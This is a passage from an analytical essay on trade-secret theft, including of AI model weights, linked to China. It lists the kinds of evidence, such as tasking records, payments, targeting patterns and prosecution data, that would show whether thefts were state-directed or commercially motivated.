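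Most trade-secret disputes don't involve foreign governments. *Empirical Evidence on Trade Secrets Theft*, another part of the CIGI paper, suggests that secrets leak mainly when employees change jobs, usually within one country. It gives the example of Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who left Google for Uber. The resulting lawsuit by Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, ended in a $245 million settlement.

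These are well-known cases, not a random sample, so they can't show whether Chinese companies receive more stolen technology than other companies. They do show which details can be explained without reference to China.

### Evidence that would separate the readings

More cases of the familiar kind would add little. The following observations would be much more informative, and most could come from a single well-documented case or a good set of records.

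- **Tasking records.** An official's request for a named company's model weights or training code, dated before the theft, would show that the state took the initiative. A request for "advanced AI technology" would be weaker, because an ambitious go-between could have written it.
- **Payments from security bodies.** Money that an intelligence service or the military paid on delivery would be far more telling than a startup subsidy, which honest companies also receive.
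- **Targets that follow the AI frontier.** If attempted thefts moved to a new company within months of its taking the lead in AI, while attempts to steal seeds, paint and turbines declined, someone would probably be setting priorities. Investigators would need to count attempts in every industry to see this, because more AI theft could just mean that AI had become more valuable.
- **Delivery against commercial interest.** A thief who wants money sells to the highest bidder. Stolen technology that regularly went to a laboratory chosen by the state, even when a private company would have paid more, would suggest direction.
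- **Internal measures of success.** Documents that judged an operation by how far it put China ahead of the United States would support racing. Documents that judged it by imports replaced or factories opened would support ordinary acquisition, even if spies had done the work.
- **Theft between Chinese companies.** If Chinese AI companies steal from each other about as readily as they steal from American ones, competition for customers is probably the main motive.
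- **Cases that prosecutors decline.** If the Justice Department regularly declined to charge engineers who took files to Canada or Germany but charged similar conduct involving China, the inflated prosecution reading would gain support. Equal treatment would weaken it.

The US government holds some of the records needed for the last comparison. Without naming any suspect, the FBI could publish how many investigations it opens for each country, how many it closes without charges and how many began with a company's complaint. Researchers could then estimate how much of China's share of cases is due to where the FBI looks for them.
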